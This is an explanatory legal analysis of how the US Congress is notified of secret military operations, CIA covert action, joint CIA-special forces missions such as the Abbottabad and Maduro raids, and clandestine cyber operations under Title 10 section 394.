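In 2003 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed giving the intelligence committees a say over unacknowledged special operations, but the Pentagon and the armed services committees defeated the proposal. Congress has since put the main notice requirements in the annual defense authorization act, which the armed services committees write. The notices go to the defense committees, and none involves a presidential finding.

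### Notice within 48 hours

Section 130f of Title 10, which became law in December 2013, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees in writing of every "sensitive military operation". The notice originally had to come "promptly" after the operation, and in 2016 Congress set a limit of 48 hours.

The original definition covered operations to kill or capture people outside the United States and outside any "theater of major hostilities". It applied mainly to operations under the authorization Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it suited raids and drone strikes against al Qaeda in places where the United States was not fighting a large war. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code show three later versions:

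- In 2016 Congress extended the definition to operations in self-defense or in defense of foreign partners. It also added operations in which a foreign partner, working with American forces, tries to kill or capture specific people. American operations counted only "outside a declared theater of active armed conflict".
- In 2018 it removed the words about declared theaters and exempted operations in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq by name.
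- In 2021 it removed that exemption and added operations to free someone from hostile foreign forces.

A raid in Syria now requires the same notice as one in Yemen, but the 2018 wording may have narrowed the law. The 2016 version required the Pentagon to report any American operation to kill or capture people outside a declared theater, whoever the target was. The 2018 version covers American and partner operations in a single clause, which ends "that targets a specific individual or individuals". Read naturally, that condition now applies to both. The Pentagon might therefore not have to give notice of a planned strike on a training camp, aimed at whoever is there, unless it justified the strike as self-defense.

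Of the four operations imagined in the previous section, only killing the terrorist clearly requires notice under section 130f. Renting the warehouse and bribing the border guards do not, and neither does blowing up the radar station, although that could start a war. Chesney had proposed requiring approval by the President or the Secretary, but Congress required only a report afterwards, even for a killing.

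Section 130f applies to operations "conducted under this title", a phrase that makes sense only as shorthand for operations under military command. A raid that soldiers carry out under the CIA's direction therefore falls outside the 48-hour rule, but the Secretary of Defense must still brief the defense committees periodically on the personnel and equipment he lends to such operations. A notice under section 130f cannot replace a presidential finding, because the section leaves the National Security Act's requirements unchanged.

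The Secretary writes the procedures for these notices but must tell the committees at least 14 days before changing them. If an operation leaks, he must inform them immediately, as far as practicable. He can do this orally if he follows up in writing within 48 hours. Section 130f has no equivalent of the Gang of Eight, so it does not let him tell only a few leaders.

Since 2018, the Secretary of Defense has also had to notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of deciding that a foreign partner force is eligible for American protection. Such a decision can draw American troops into a fight that began without them. The clause still uses the old number of a paragraph that Congress renumbered in 2021. The error probably has no practical effect, but Congress has done little to tidy the law since.

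### Paying partners and preparing the ground

Congress gets earlier notice when the Pentagon wants to pay foreigners. Section 127e of Title 10 lets the Secretary spend up to $100 million a year on foreign forces, irregular fighters, groups or individuals who support American special operations against terrorists. It does not authorize covert action. The American ambassador in the country concerned must agree to the support. The Secretary must notify the defense committees 15 days before it begins, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

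Prior notice is unusual for the Pentagon, and DeVine calls it "not typical" for sensitive activities that support a larger military operation. It is easier to give for a partnership, which can last for years, than for a capture, when the chance may last an hour. But the committees learn in advance only about the partnership, not about each mission. If the partner force later kills a particular militant in coordination with American troops, the Pentagon must report the killing separately under section 130f.

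Section 127d is a similar provision for irregular warfare, in which special operations forces support foreign partners against hostile states as well as armed groups. Its annual limit is $20 million.

The Pentagon's secret preparations for possible wars have a looser rule. Under section 127f, the Secretary can spend up to $15 million in total on clandestine activities that he considers proper for "preparation of the environment". The assistant secretary responsible for special operations briefs the defense committees every quarter. If the Pentagon used this money for the warehouse or the border guards, the committees might hear about it three months later. The committees also receive monthly briefings on counterterrorism operations, excluding covert action.

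### "Fully and currently informed"

The newest requirement, section 130g of Title 10, is broader. The Pentagon must keep the defense committees "fully and currently informed" of its sensitive activities and tell them of any compromise or failure within 48 hours.

Congress almost certainly created this section in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code lists 130g as unused, because Congress had moved an earlier section 130g to section 394. The House passed its version of the act on 10 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. By June 2026, two new sections were numbered 130g, and a Senate bill proposed to renumber the second as 130h.

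The words "fully and currently informed" come from the intelligence laws, where they cover significant planned activities as well as current ones. Because Title 10 uses the same words, the defense committees can argue for asking about an operation while it is still being planned, instead of waiting for a notice after it ends. The wording also partly addresses the House Intelligence Committee's 2009 complaint about secret preparations for war, although section 130g sends the information to the defense committees rather than to that committee.

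The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would apply section 130g's requirements to notices about irregular warfare partners and raise the spending limit for those partners to $30 million. Another provision in the bill has the same heading as section 130f, so the committee probably wants to change the 48-hour notice too.

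The bill would also require the Secretary to report every year, for five years, on the military's rules of engagement. Each report would list every "declared hostile force" (a group that American troops may attack without first seeing a hostile act or sign of hostile intent) and give the legal basis for each designation. That would help with Chesney's concern that it is often unclear which groups count as the enemy.

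None of this had become law by mid-November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a motion to limit debate on taking up the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), published on 17 November, lists negotiating and passing a final bill among Congress's tasks after the elections.

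### How the rules compare

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 also gives the President 48 hours to report to the leaders of both chambers after sending forces into hostilities, among other cases. Unlike the other rules, it limits how long an operation may last. The President must withdraw the forces within 60 days of that report unless Congress approves or extends the operation, with up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to leave safely.

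Few secret operations would reach the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, since a raid is over in a night. Even a long campaign may not count as "hostilities" under the Resolution, as the Obama administration argued about Libya in 2011. A notice under section 130f doesn't start the 60-day clock, because the section does not alter the Resolution.

The table compares the main rules. Cyber operations have further notices of their own, under sections 394 to 396 of Title 10.

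| Rule | Who approves | When Congress hears | Who hears | Does the authority lapse? | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action (50 U.S.C. 3093) | The President, in a finding | Before it begins, or "in a timely fashion" | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight | No, but limits on access need renewal every 180 days | Traditional military activities, intelligence collection and other listed exceptions |
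| Sensitive military operations (10 U.S.C. 130f) | Depends on the execute order | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defense committees | No | Most sabotage, bribery and spying; operations under CIA direction |
| Counterterrorism partners (10 U.S.C. 127e) | The Secretary of Defense, with the ambassador's agreement | 15 days before, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances | Defense committees | No, but spending has an annual limit | Covert action; support for other purposes |
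| Preparation of the environment (10 U.S.C. 127f) | The Secretary of Defense | Every quarter | Defense committees | No, but spending has a limit | Activities the Pentagon pays for in other ways |
| Sensitive activities (10 U.S.C. 130g) | Depends on the execute order | Continuously, and within 48 hours of a compromise or failure | Defense committees | No | Activities that do not count as sensitive |
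| War Powers Resolution (50 U.S.C. 1541 and following) | The President | Within 48 hours of forces entering hostilities | Leaders of both chambers, then the foreign affairs committees | Yes, after 60 days, plus up to 30 for withdrawal | Most operations short of "hostilities" |

### Who sees the whole picture?

Three sets of committees receive these notices, and a single mission can involve several of the rules. On 4 October 2017, militants in Niger ambushed eleven American Special Forces soldiers traveling with a small local convoy and killed four of them. Several members of the Senate Armed Services Committee said they had known little about what American troops were doing there. One of them, Tim Kaine, called the mission's legal authorization, for training and equipping local forces, "a fig leaf" and accused the military of hiding the mission's true nature.

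The law professor Hathaway and her co-authors think the main problem was in Congress. The executive branch had told various committees about parts of its work in Niger, but nobody had been able to put the parts together. A former congressional staff member told Hathaway's team that the Pentagon was working with Niger's forces under several legal authorities. Some covered training and equipment, and others probably covered clandestine special operations. The Pentagon probably told Congress about each authority separately.

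The evidence comes largely from interviews with current and former lawyers and staff in Congress and the executive branch. The staff member was reconstructing events, using phrases such as "from what I could piece together." Senators also had a reason to claim ignorance after four soldiers had died. Still, the account fits how the notice laws work. Section 127e requires notice about a partner force and section 130f requires notice about a raid, but neither requires the Pentagon to describe everything it is doing in a country.

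Hathaway and her co-authors give hypothetical examples of decisions that could suffer. The armed services committees might approve a program to train a partner force without knowing that the CIA is already running essentially the same one. The foreign affairs committees might vote to authorize force without knowing that a covert operation could achieve a similar purpose at less risk. Both examples are plausible because the committees concerned have no general right to see findings.

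A defender of the present system could reply that special operations need overseers who know the military, because judging a raid takes some understanding of the units involved, their rules of engagement and the armies they work with. The armed services committees have that knowledge, and Pentagon officials have a reason to answer their questions because the committees control the annual defense bill. Every additional committee also increases the risk of a leak, as Colby warned in 1974.

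This is a good reason for the armed services committees to take the lead, but a weak one for keeping everyone else uninformed. Niger also weakens the argument. John McCain chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, yet he said he knew "[v]ery little" about the American presence there, despite his committee's knowledge of the military.

The same fact is a problem for Hathaway's argument. The staff member blamed divisions "within and across committees", and better communication between committees will not help much if one committee cannot connect the notices it already receives. It might help more if the Pentagon gave a single account of all its activities in a country, whichever committee reads it.

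Hathaway and her co-authors recommend more members who sit on several committees, joint briefings, changes to classification procedures, and a congressional version of the National Security Council, rather than replacing the committees with a single "super committee". Some of this already happens on a small scale. DeVine notes that the rules of both chambers reserve seats on the intelligence committees for members of the defense committees. The Pentagon also briefs both sets of committees every quarter on the Defense Clandestine Service, its own network of intelligence officers. Joint briefings on special operations would therefore not be a big change.

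Congress could also require the Pentagon to send copies of its section 130f notices to the intelligence committees. But the armed services committees write the defense authorization act, the natural place for that change, and they helped defeat the 2003 proposal.

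## What happens when the CIA and special operations forces work together?

Congress wrote one set of rules for covert action and another for secret military operations. Since 2001, CIA officers and special operations troops have often worked on the same operations. Which rules apply usually depends on which organization directs the operation, even if most of the people carrying it out belong to the other.

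### How the two came to overlap

In 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent Delta Force to rescue American hostages in Tehran. The CIA could not provide the intelligence and secret logistical help that the rescuers needed, and the mission ended in a fatal accident at a staging area in Iran. According to Chesney, special operations commanders concluded that nobody in the government could give them such support. In the following years the military tried to develop skills like the CIA's.

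After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the CIA became more like the military. On 17 September George W. Bush reportedly signed an order that let it kill or capture al Qaeda members around the world. In 2003 or 2004 an execute order gave the military comparable authority in at least 15 countries. JSOC could kill al Qaeda members in Iraq and Afghanistan without higher approval, but it needed the Secretary of Defense's approval in Somalia and the President's in Pakistan or Syria.

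JSOC also acquired its own intelligence division, drones and satellites. *The Changing Role of Law in Security Governance* (Zoli, 2017) quotes its former commander, General Stanley McChrystal, as saying it became "80 percent intelligence". In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended that the Pentagon take over all paramilitary operations. The Pentagon and the CIA both advised Bush against this, and each kept its own forces.

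### Shared missions

In the simplest arrangement, military units work under CIA direction for a particular mission. On 26 October 2008, for example, special operations troops raided a target in Syria in support of a CIA-directed operation. Such an operation cannot qualify for the traditional military activities exception, which requires a military commander to direct and control it. If the government meant to hide its role in Syria, the raid needed a presidential finding, and the intelligence committees had a right to be notified.

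Units that mix CIA and military personnel are harder to classify. The CIA and the military formed "Omega" or "cross matrix" teams in Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen, whose members wore civilian clothes and drove Toyota pickup trucks. The teams looked for sources and leads, but they also had to be ready to go in first as part of a larger attacking force. They crossed into Pakistan several times, on missions that two *Washington Post* reporters described as a virtual test run for the bin Laden raid. A team could recruit an informant, which needs no finding, and carry out an attack an hour later. The attack was either covert action or a traditional military activity, depending on who gave the order and whether the government intended to acknowledge it.

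The drone campaign in Pakistan also combined the CIA and the military. In 2011 the CIA reportedly commanded about thirty armed drones there, but Air Force personnel flew them from a base in the United States. The CIA launched 53 strikes in Pakistan in 2009 and 118 in 2010. Because the campaign was covert action, the finding should have named the Defense Department as well as the CIA if the Air Force played a significant part. The intelligence committees had the right to hear about the strikes, but the armed services committees did not, although members of the armed forces were firing the missiles.

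In Yemen the CIA and the military ran parallel campaigns. After the CIA's strike on al-Harthi in 2002, the United States apparently did not use lethal force there again until 2009. The military then carried out the attacks alone for about two years, with aircraft, cruise missiles and its own drones. According to Chesney, no statute at the time required the Pentagon to report operations like these to the armed services committees the way the CIA had to report covert action, though the Pentagon did share some information. The classified annex that Congress received with President Barack Obama's War Powers report of June 2011 may also have covered some of the strikes.

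The CIA joined the campaign that summer, using a new base on the Arabian Peninsula. On 30 September 2011, CIA drones from that base and military drones from Djibouti killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born member of al Qaeda's branch in Yemen. All the drones operated under CIA authority, so the strike came under the covert action rules, which required notice to the intelligence committees. The Pentagon's later 48-hour rule would not cover such a strike.

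### The raid on Abbottabad

The 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, is the best-known case of the military working for the CIA. Obama said on television that night that he had told CIA director Leon Panetta to make killing or capturing bin Laden the top priority of the war against al Qaeda, and that a small team of Americans had carried out the raid at his direction. The Navy SEALs apparently entered Pakistan without its government's knowledge or consent. One of their helicopters crashed, but they killed bin Laden.

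As Panetta described it, the order went from the President through him to Admiral McRaven of JSOC. Conducting the raid under CIA authority probably did not change who had to approve it. In the versions of the military's execute order that reporters have described, JSOC already needed the President's approval to kill an al Qaeda member in Pakistan.

Chesney suggests other reasons for putting the CIA in charge of operations like this one. Pakistani officials might prefer to be able to say that the American military never formally operated in their country. The CIA could also reasonably expect a leading part in ending a decade-long search. Another reason was deniability, but a prize-winning National War College essay on the raid by Berger (2012), an Army lieutenant colonel, shows how little of it the operation offered. The government would announce a successful raid, and the wreckage would reveal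 who was responsible for one that failed badly. Berger thinks Washington could have denied everything only if the SEALs had turned back early, for instance because Pakistan had detected them.

The raid may not have been covert action at all. Zoli notes that officials who called it covert while describing it in public appeared to contradict the legal definition. Their later statements do not settle the question, because the definition depends on what the government intended beforehand. But if Obama always meant to announce a success and deny only an aborted attempt, he intended to hide the American role only if the raid was aborted, and the statute does not address that kind of conditional intention. Treating the raid as covert action was the cautious choice because it triggered the stricter rules on presidential approval and notice.

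Those rules required a finding, which could be an existing one. Bush's 2001 order authorized the CIA to kill bin Laden, and Obama may have relied on it. In that case, he had to ensure that Congress received written notice of a "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. The raid met at least two of the factors for judging significance that Congress had added to the law months earlier. It carried a significant risk of loss of life and, if disclosed, a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations. Whether he used a new finding or an existing one, the President could limit advance notice to the Gang of Eight. Panetta's account of the chain of command does not show which route Obama took or when congressional leaders heard. Most members of Congress probably learned of the raid when the public did.

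### Who commanded the SEALs?

Berger accepts that the raid was lawful under American law but objects to Panetta's claim that he commanded it. In the armed forces, command is a legal power that comes with an officer's rank and assignment. Under Army regulations the President is the only civilian who may exercise it, and by law he does so through the Secretary of Defense. The CIA's director has no such power. Berger argues that the director can be in charge of service members but cannot give them an order that military law obliges them to obey. The President also cannot simply swap the two officials' duties, because the Senate confirmed each of them for a particular job.

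Berger's greater worry is what happens to service members under CIA control if an enemy captures them. Soldiers normally have combatant immunity, which means that the enemy may hold them as prisoners of war but may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war. Spies have no such protection. For fighters outside a country's regular forces, the Third Geneva Convention grants prisoner-of-war status only if they:

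- serve under a responsible commander;
- wear a distinctive sign that others can recognize at a distance;
- carry their arms openly;
- follow the laws of war.

Berger thinks troops who no longer answer to the Secretary of Defense start to look like these irregular groups. If Pakistan had captured the SEALs, the United States would have demanded that it treat them as prisoners of war, but the unusual chain of command could have weakened that demand. He also fears that other countries will copy the arrangement.

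Berger prefers the way the military rescued an American citizen in Somalia in early 2012. The troops operated in secret but under military command, and Obama reported the operation to Congress in a letter "consistent with the War Powers Resolution". Berger thinks raids like the one on Abbottabad should be run the same way, as traditional military activities. If the President insists on covert action, Berger wants him to keep the military chain of command. He also wants the government to reconsider the 9/11 Commission's proposal to give the Pentagon responsibility for paramilitary covert action.

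One possible reply is that the SEALs did not have to take orders from a civilian, since Panetta said that McRaven was "the real commander". They obeyed McRaven, an admiral, who answered to Panetta, who answered to the President. This arrangement fits Wall's view that military units may lawfully support CIA missions. The 1986 law on military command also lets the President make exceptions to the usual structure, and Berger himself reads it as covering military participation in covert action.

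The reply is convincing on accountability, because there was a single line of responsibility and Obama publicly said the decision was his. It does less to answer the worry about capture, but Berger's argument on that point also has weaknesses. The SEALs were still members of the Navy, and the Convention's four conditions apply to fighters who do not belong to a country's armed forces. The United States and Pakistan were also not at war, so it is unclear whether prisoner-of-war rules would have applied at all, whoever was in command. For anyone captured, the Omega teams' civilian clothes seem a more serious danger than the question of who commands them.

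Berger's case is stronger against routinely using CIA control to hide troops. In March 2012 the Associated Press reported that Pentagon officials were considering putting elite units in Afghanistan under the CIA after 2014. The US and Afghan governments could then have said that no American troops remained in the country. The service members would have faced most of the risk, and Berger thinks they should at least know what protection they might be losing.

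### Can the CIA enter a country without its consent?

Officials have repeatedly told reporters that it is easier for the CIA than for the military to operate in a country without its government's permission. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Obama administration was considering putting JSOC units in Yemen under CIA authority for this reason. Some people conclude that Title 50 permits the CIA to break international law. Berger quotes a former White House official's account of Vice President Al Gore saying: "Of course it's a violation of international law, that's why it's a covert action."

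Chesney thinks this is mostly a misunderstanding. He starts with the United Nations Charter, which forbids a state to use force against another state's territory. The exceptions include the other state's consent, authorization by the Security Council and self-defense. None of them depends on whether the attacker is a soldier or a spy, or on whether their government admits the attack.

Chesney then asks what Congress has authorized. International law does not clearly prohibit spying, or covert action that stops short of force. If it does, Congress must have meant the CIA to do some of these things anyway, since Congress has regulated them for decades without stopping them. But he finds nothing in the text or history of Title 50 to suggest that Congress let the CIA use armed force without a justification such as self-defense or consent.

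If the two organizations are in the same legal position, something else must explain the difference officials describe, and Chesney attributes it to the President's own orders. The military's execute orders apparently required more deference to host governments than the CIA's findings did, so moving a JSOC unit under CIA authority freed it from a restriction the executive branch had imposed on itself. He infers this from press reports because the orders are secret.

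The history of the drone campaign in Pakistan supports him. Until 2008 American policy was to get Pakistan's consent before a strike. A former official recalled that Pakistan's answer was "No", "We're thinking about it" or "Oops, where did the target go?" That summer Bush ordered that Pakistani officials be told about a strike only while it was happening or a few minutes later. His order expanded the CIA's freedom to act without consent, though Congress had not changed the law.

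The President could presumably have loosened the military's orders as well. Using CIA authority therefore did not legally justify entering Pakistan to kill bin Laden. The best available justification was self-defense, which some lawyers extend to attacks on an armed group in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop it. That argument would have been no stronger or weaker with the Secretary of Defense in the chain of command.

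Chesney is more certain about the law of war, which covers, for example, whom a force may target and how much harm to civilians it may risk. The Geneva and Hague Conventions bind the United States as a whole, with no exemption for civilian agencies or unacknowledged operations. In a 2010 speech, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that American drone strikes complied with the law of war. He did not name the CIA, but most of the audience understood him to be defending its campaign.

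As a matter of policy, the Pentagon applies law-of-war standards to all its operations, even where the law does not require it, while the CIA had announced no comparable rule when Chesney wrote. He points out that the military was therefore more constrained than the CIA only where the law of war did not apply. The military has also long taught this law to its members, which the CIA traditionally has not done. Chesney recommends that Congress and the executive branch state plainly that both the military and the CIA must comply with it. That would be an easy reform, but outsiders would still have little way to check whether a covert strike met the standard.

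### Venezuela: open strikes and a secret authorization

The campaign against Venezuela in 2025 and 2026 used both CIA and military authority, and much of it was public. From early September 2025, American forces attacked boats in the Caribbean that the administration accused of smuggling drugs. By mid-October they had destroyed at least five boats and killed 27 people, according to Castanet's *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*.

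That month President Donald Trump confirmed a *New York Times* report that he had authorized the CIA to conduct covert operations in Venezuela. He gave two reasons, saying that Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and that drugs were arriving from there by sea. He would not say whether the CIA could act against President Nicolás Maduro.

Presidents rarely admit giving such an authorization. Trump did, but his admission did not take the CIA's work outside the covert action rules. The CIA could still carry out particular operations in which it meant to hide the American role, so the law still required a finding and, normally, notice to Congress before the CIA acted. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, complained of "no transparency, oversight or apparent guardrails". Her committee has no general right to see findings, so she could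 have been uninformed even if the administration had followed the law.

Trump also said in October that he was "looking at land" for further strikes. In December news organizations reported, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA had attacked a dock on the Venezuelan coast with a drone. If the CIA did carry out the strike, the finding had to cover lethal force on Venezuelan territory, and the committees should have received written notice of the strike as a significant undertaking.

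The boat strikes were not covert, because Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, posted videos of them on social media. The War Powers Resolution's reporting duty applies if the strikes count as "hostilities". It is less clear whether the Pentagon's duty to report within 48 hours applies, because the current wording seems to cover only operations that target specific people, and the Pentagon could argue that it was targeting boats regardless of who was on board.

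Congress apparently knew little more than the public about whether the strikes were justified. According to two unnamed officials, the administration gave lawmakers no hard evidence that the boats were carrying drugs and referred them to the videos. Lawmakers said they had received little detail on how the administration had decided that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels, or which groups it considered "unlawful combatants".

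### The capture of Maduro

In early January 2026 the American military captured Maduro and took him to the United States to face drug charges. At a press conference on 3 January, Secretary of State Marco Rubio confirmed that the administration had not told members of Congress beforehand. Trump said he had been worried about leaks.

Michael Glennon, a professor of constitutional and international law at Tufts University, told the fact-checking organization PolitiFact that the raid "simply cannot fit" the definition of covert action. Almost every military operation has secret aspects, but an operation is covert action only if the government intends to hide its role. The raid's purpose strengthens his argument, because the United States could not have intended to conceal its part in capturing a man it meant to put on trial.

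Glennon's reading also casts doubt on calling the bin Laden raid covert action, since Obama announced that success as quickly as Trump announced his. A defender of the label could say that both Presidents might have denied an aborted mission, but by that standard almost any secret raid could count as covert action, because commanders usually hope to keep an aborted attempt quiet.

The classification matters because the covert action law would have let Trump tell only the Gang of Eight, or explain afterwards why he had told nobody. The War Powers Resolution instead requires him to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, with no exception for fear of leaks. Administrations have long told the Gang of Eight before open military operations, and PolitiFact regards this practice as supported by federal law. The Trump administration had already departed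 from it in June 2025, when it told Republicans but not Democrats about the coming strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities.

Trump's lawyers could answer that consultation was not "possible" if a leak might have warned Maduro and endangered the troops. That serious concern explains why a President would want to tell very few people, very late, but it does not show that consulting anyone was impossible. Courts have given little guidance on such disputes, so in practice the President's interpretation prevails unless Congress objects effectively. Sarah Burns, a political scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told PolitiFact that Congress would have to pass legislation with greater consequences for a President who disobeys.

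The 48-hour rule fits this raid much better than it fits the boat strikes, because the troops were after a specific person. Under that rule, the Pentagon should have notified the defense committees afterwards. The rule would not have given any member a chance to object beforehand.

If the CIA secretly supported the raid, its part could still have been covert action and needed a finding, even though the raid did not need one.

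### The CIA's task force on Cuba

In August 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly set up a task force on Cuba. According to Infobae's *La CIA forma un grupo operativo secreto sobre Cuba* (2026), a Spanish version of the report, the group has begun to bring in analysts, cyber specialists, experts in covert influence and officers who recruit spies. It aims to divide the Cuban political elite and press the leadership to replace hardliners with people more willing to accept Trump's demands.

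The task force is not allowed to carry out lethal operations and has no organized Cuban partners, unlike the group the CIA created in 1960, which oversaw the failed Bay of Pigs invasion the following year. But the President can change the task force's powers at any time. The government has also made Cuba a top intelligence priority, alongside China, Iran and Russia, and the new information will help the military update its options for a possible attack.

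These details come from unnamed people briefed on the decision, and the CIA declined to comment. Later commentary mostly repeats the same reporting. Cuba's deputy foreign minister, Carlos Fernández de Cossío, told The Nation, which published *The CIA Targets Cuba… Again*, that the plan was "no surprise", given the CIA's past operations against his country. His comment reflects Havana's view of the report but does not confirm it.

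The task force's work would fall under two sets of rules. Recruiting Cuban officials as sources is intelligence collection, but secretly trying to change who holds power in Havana is covert action and needs a finding. Both the finding and the date the intelligence committees received it would be secret.

*The Third Door* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, criticizes the legal limits for depending on who carries out an operation. American troops fighting to change Cuba's government would face the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, but a CIA campaign with the same goal could continue indefinitely. The article rejects a time limit for such campaigns, arguing that regulating them would make them seem legitimate. It calls on Congress to ban any covert action meant to change the composition of a foreign government.

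The comparison describes the statutes correctly, though the 60-day limit has been a weak restraint in practice. The proposed ban would go further than the Church Committee's, which would have protected only democratic governments and so would not have covered Cuba. The proposed ban would also be hard to apply, because secretly passing a Cuban official evidence of a rival's corruption might be an attempt to change the government or an ordinary way of recruiting him as a source.

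Under current law, Congress's chance to respond would depend on which organization Trump used next. If he gave the task force lethal powers, the intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight should normally receive written notice before it used them. If he sent special operations troops to seize a Cuban leader, as he did with Maduro, the defense committees would be owed written notice within 48 hours after the raid.

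## Which rules govern secret cyber operations?

The 1991 rules classify a secret operation by its purpose, its commander and whether the government intends to admit it. Cyber operations are hard to classify this way. The same break-in can serve spying or sabotage, its effects can reach countries the attacker did not target, and the operators may work for an intelligence agency and a military command at once. In August 2018 Congress settled most of the legal question in the Pentagon's favor.

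### One break-in, several uses

To copy files from a foreign computer, a hacker usually has to find a flaw in it, get in, gain an administrator's privileges and leave software behind so that he can return. The same access lets him delete the files or shut the machine down, which may take only one more command. An intrusion can therefore count as intelligence collection, which needs no presidential finding, until someone uses it to cause damage.

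The owner of a computer can't tell whether an intruder plans to collect information or disrupt the system. Mangalorean's *US cyber, special Operations, central to modern war* reports that at a Senate hearing in April 2026, the Pentagon's senior cyber official, Katherine Sutton, accused adversaries of "pre-positioning disruptive capabilities" in American infrastructure. A foreign government that found American software in its power grid would probably draw the same conclusion, even if the software was there only to collect information.

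The effects of a cyber operation can also cross borders. In March 2010 the *Washington Post* described an online forum that the CIA and Saudi intelligence had set up to watch extremists. Military specialists believed militants were using it to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, and they shut it down over the CIA's objections. The shutdown accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

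### One general, two organizations

Cyber Command and the NSA have shared a single leader since 2010, when Cyber Command started work at the agency's base. According to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*, the arrangement was supposed to be temporary, but Congress has barred a split until Cyber Command has the systems and tools to operate separately.

The joint leadership of Cyber Command and the NSA has survived two changes of leader since April 2025, when Donald Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts. ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd Confirmed as USCYBERCOM, NSA Leader* reports that Lieutenant General William Hartman then ran both organizations as acting head. The Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd for the two posts on 10 March 2026 by 71 votes to 29, according to Reuters' *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*. He took over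 on 20 March and still held both in July, when Intelligence Online published *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). Rudd had told senators that joint leadership was "a very effective construct", but he promised to keep reviewing it.

One general leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which makes the legal categories harder to enforce. If the NSA has secretly entered a foreign network to collect intelligence, Cyber Command may want to use that access to attack the network, which would probably expose the access and end the collection. A single leader can settle this conflict quickly. But he may also be able to choose which organization carries out an operation, and that choice can determine whether the President has to sign a finding.

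### The dispute of 2010

When Cyber Command was new, the CIA and the Pentagon disagreed about who could attack computers outside war zones. The *Washington Post* reported in November 2010 that the CIA considered such attacks covert action and therefore its responsibility. Defense officials replied that the attacks were part of the military's fight against terrorists, who could be anywhere. The answer determined whether each attack needed a finding and notice to the intelligence committees or only an execute order.

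The 1991 test for traditional military activities did not clearly favor either side. Cyber Command's attacks would have a military commander, and the United States was openly at war with al Qaeda. But the servers might be in a friendly country, and the government might never admit the attack. That spring, the Justice Department reportedly wrote a draft opinion that avoided deciding whether such attacks were covert action. It would instead have required permission from the countries whose servers were affected. This would have protected those countries but left open who in Washington had to approve the attacks.

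In December 2011 Congress affirmed that the Pentagon could conduct offensive cyber operations at the President's direction, but it did not say whether secret ones were traditional military activities.

### From the 2012 directive to the 2018 one

Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, which set rules for approving cyber operations, in October 2012. Its contents became public the following June, when the *Guardian* published a copy leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The directive required the President's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", including deaths, major property damage, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. It also made agencies consult one another about operations, so the CIA or the State Department could object to a Pentagon plan.

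The threshold in Obama's directive depended on an operation's risk rather than its legal label, similar to what Chesney had recommended for lethal force. In August 2018, Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13.

The new directive is still classified. A law firm's alert, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), describes it as a delegation of Title 10 authority that lets Cyber Command carry out offensive operations more quickly. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, a news digest, describes it as allowing the Pentagon to start operations without prior White House approval. Neither account establishes whether the President kept the power to approve the most dangerous operations. In 2019, senior members of the House Armed Services Committee from both parties were still asking the White House for a copy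 of the directive.

The Biden administration reviewed the directive but did not abolish it. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (December 2025) cited four unnamed people who said the second Trump administration also planned to re-examine it. One person familiar with the administration's thinking spoke of wanting to "take off the kid gloves" inside agencies that already had legal authority to hack. The administration released the related cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). The White House has not announced a revised directive, though it could change a classified document without telling the public.

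### What section 394 changed

In the same month as Trump's directive, Congress extended Section 394 of Title 10 to secret operations through the defense authorization act of 13 August 2018. The section dates from 2015, when it covered military responses to foreign cyber attacks. In the report accompanying the act, House and Senate negotiators complained that doubts about what counted as covert action had led the Pentagon to propose only operations it could conduct openly, from computers that others could trace to it.

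Under the amended section, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a "clandestine military activity or operation in cyberspace" counts as a traditional military activity for the purposes of the covert action law. It has to meet these conditions:

- It is a military activity or operation in cyberspace, or an "associated preparatory action".
- The President or the Secretary of Defense has authorized it.
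- It involves secrecy, and the government intends that it "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".
- It serves at least one of three listed purposes.

An operation can meet the last condition in three ways. It can aim to deter or defend against attacks or malicious cyber activity directed at the United States or at Pentagon systems and facilities. It can support "information related capabilities", the Pentagon's term for tools such as psychological operations and deception. Or it can be carried out under a military plan that the President or the Secretary approved because hostilities were expected, "or as directed by the President or the Secretary".

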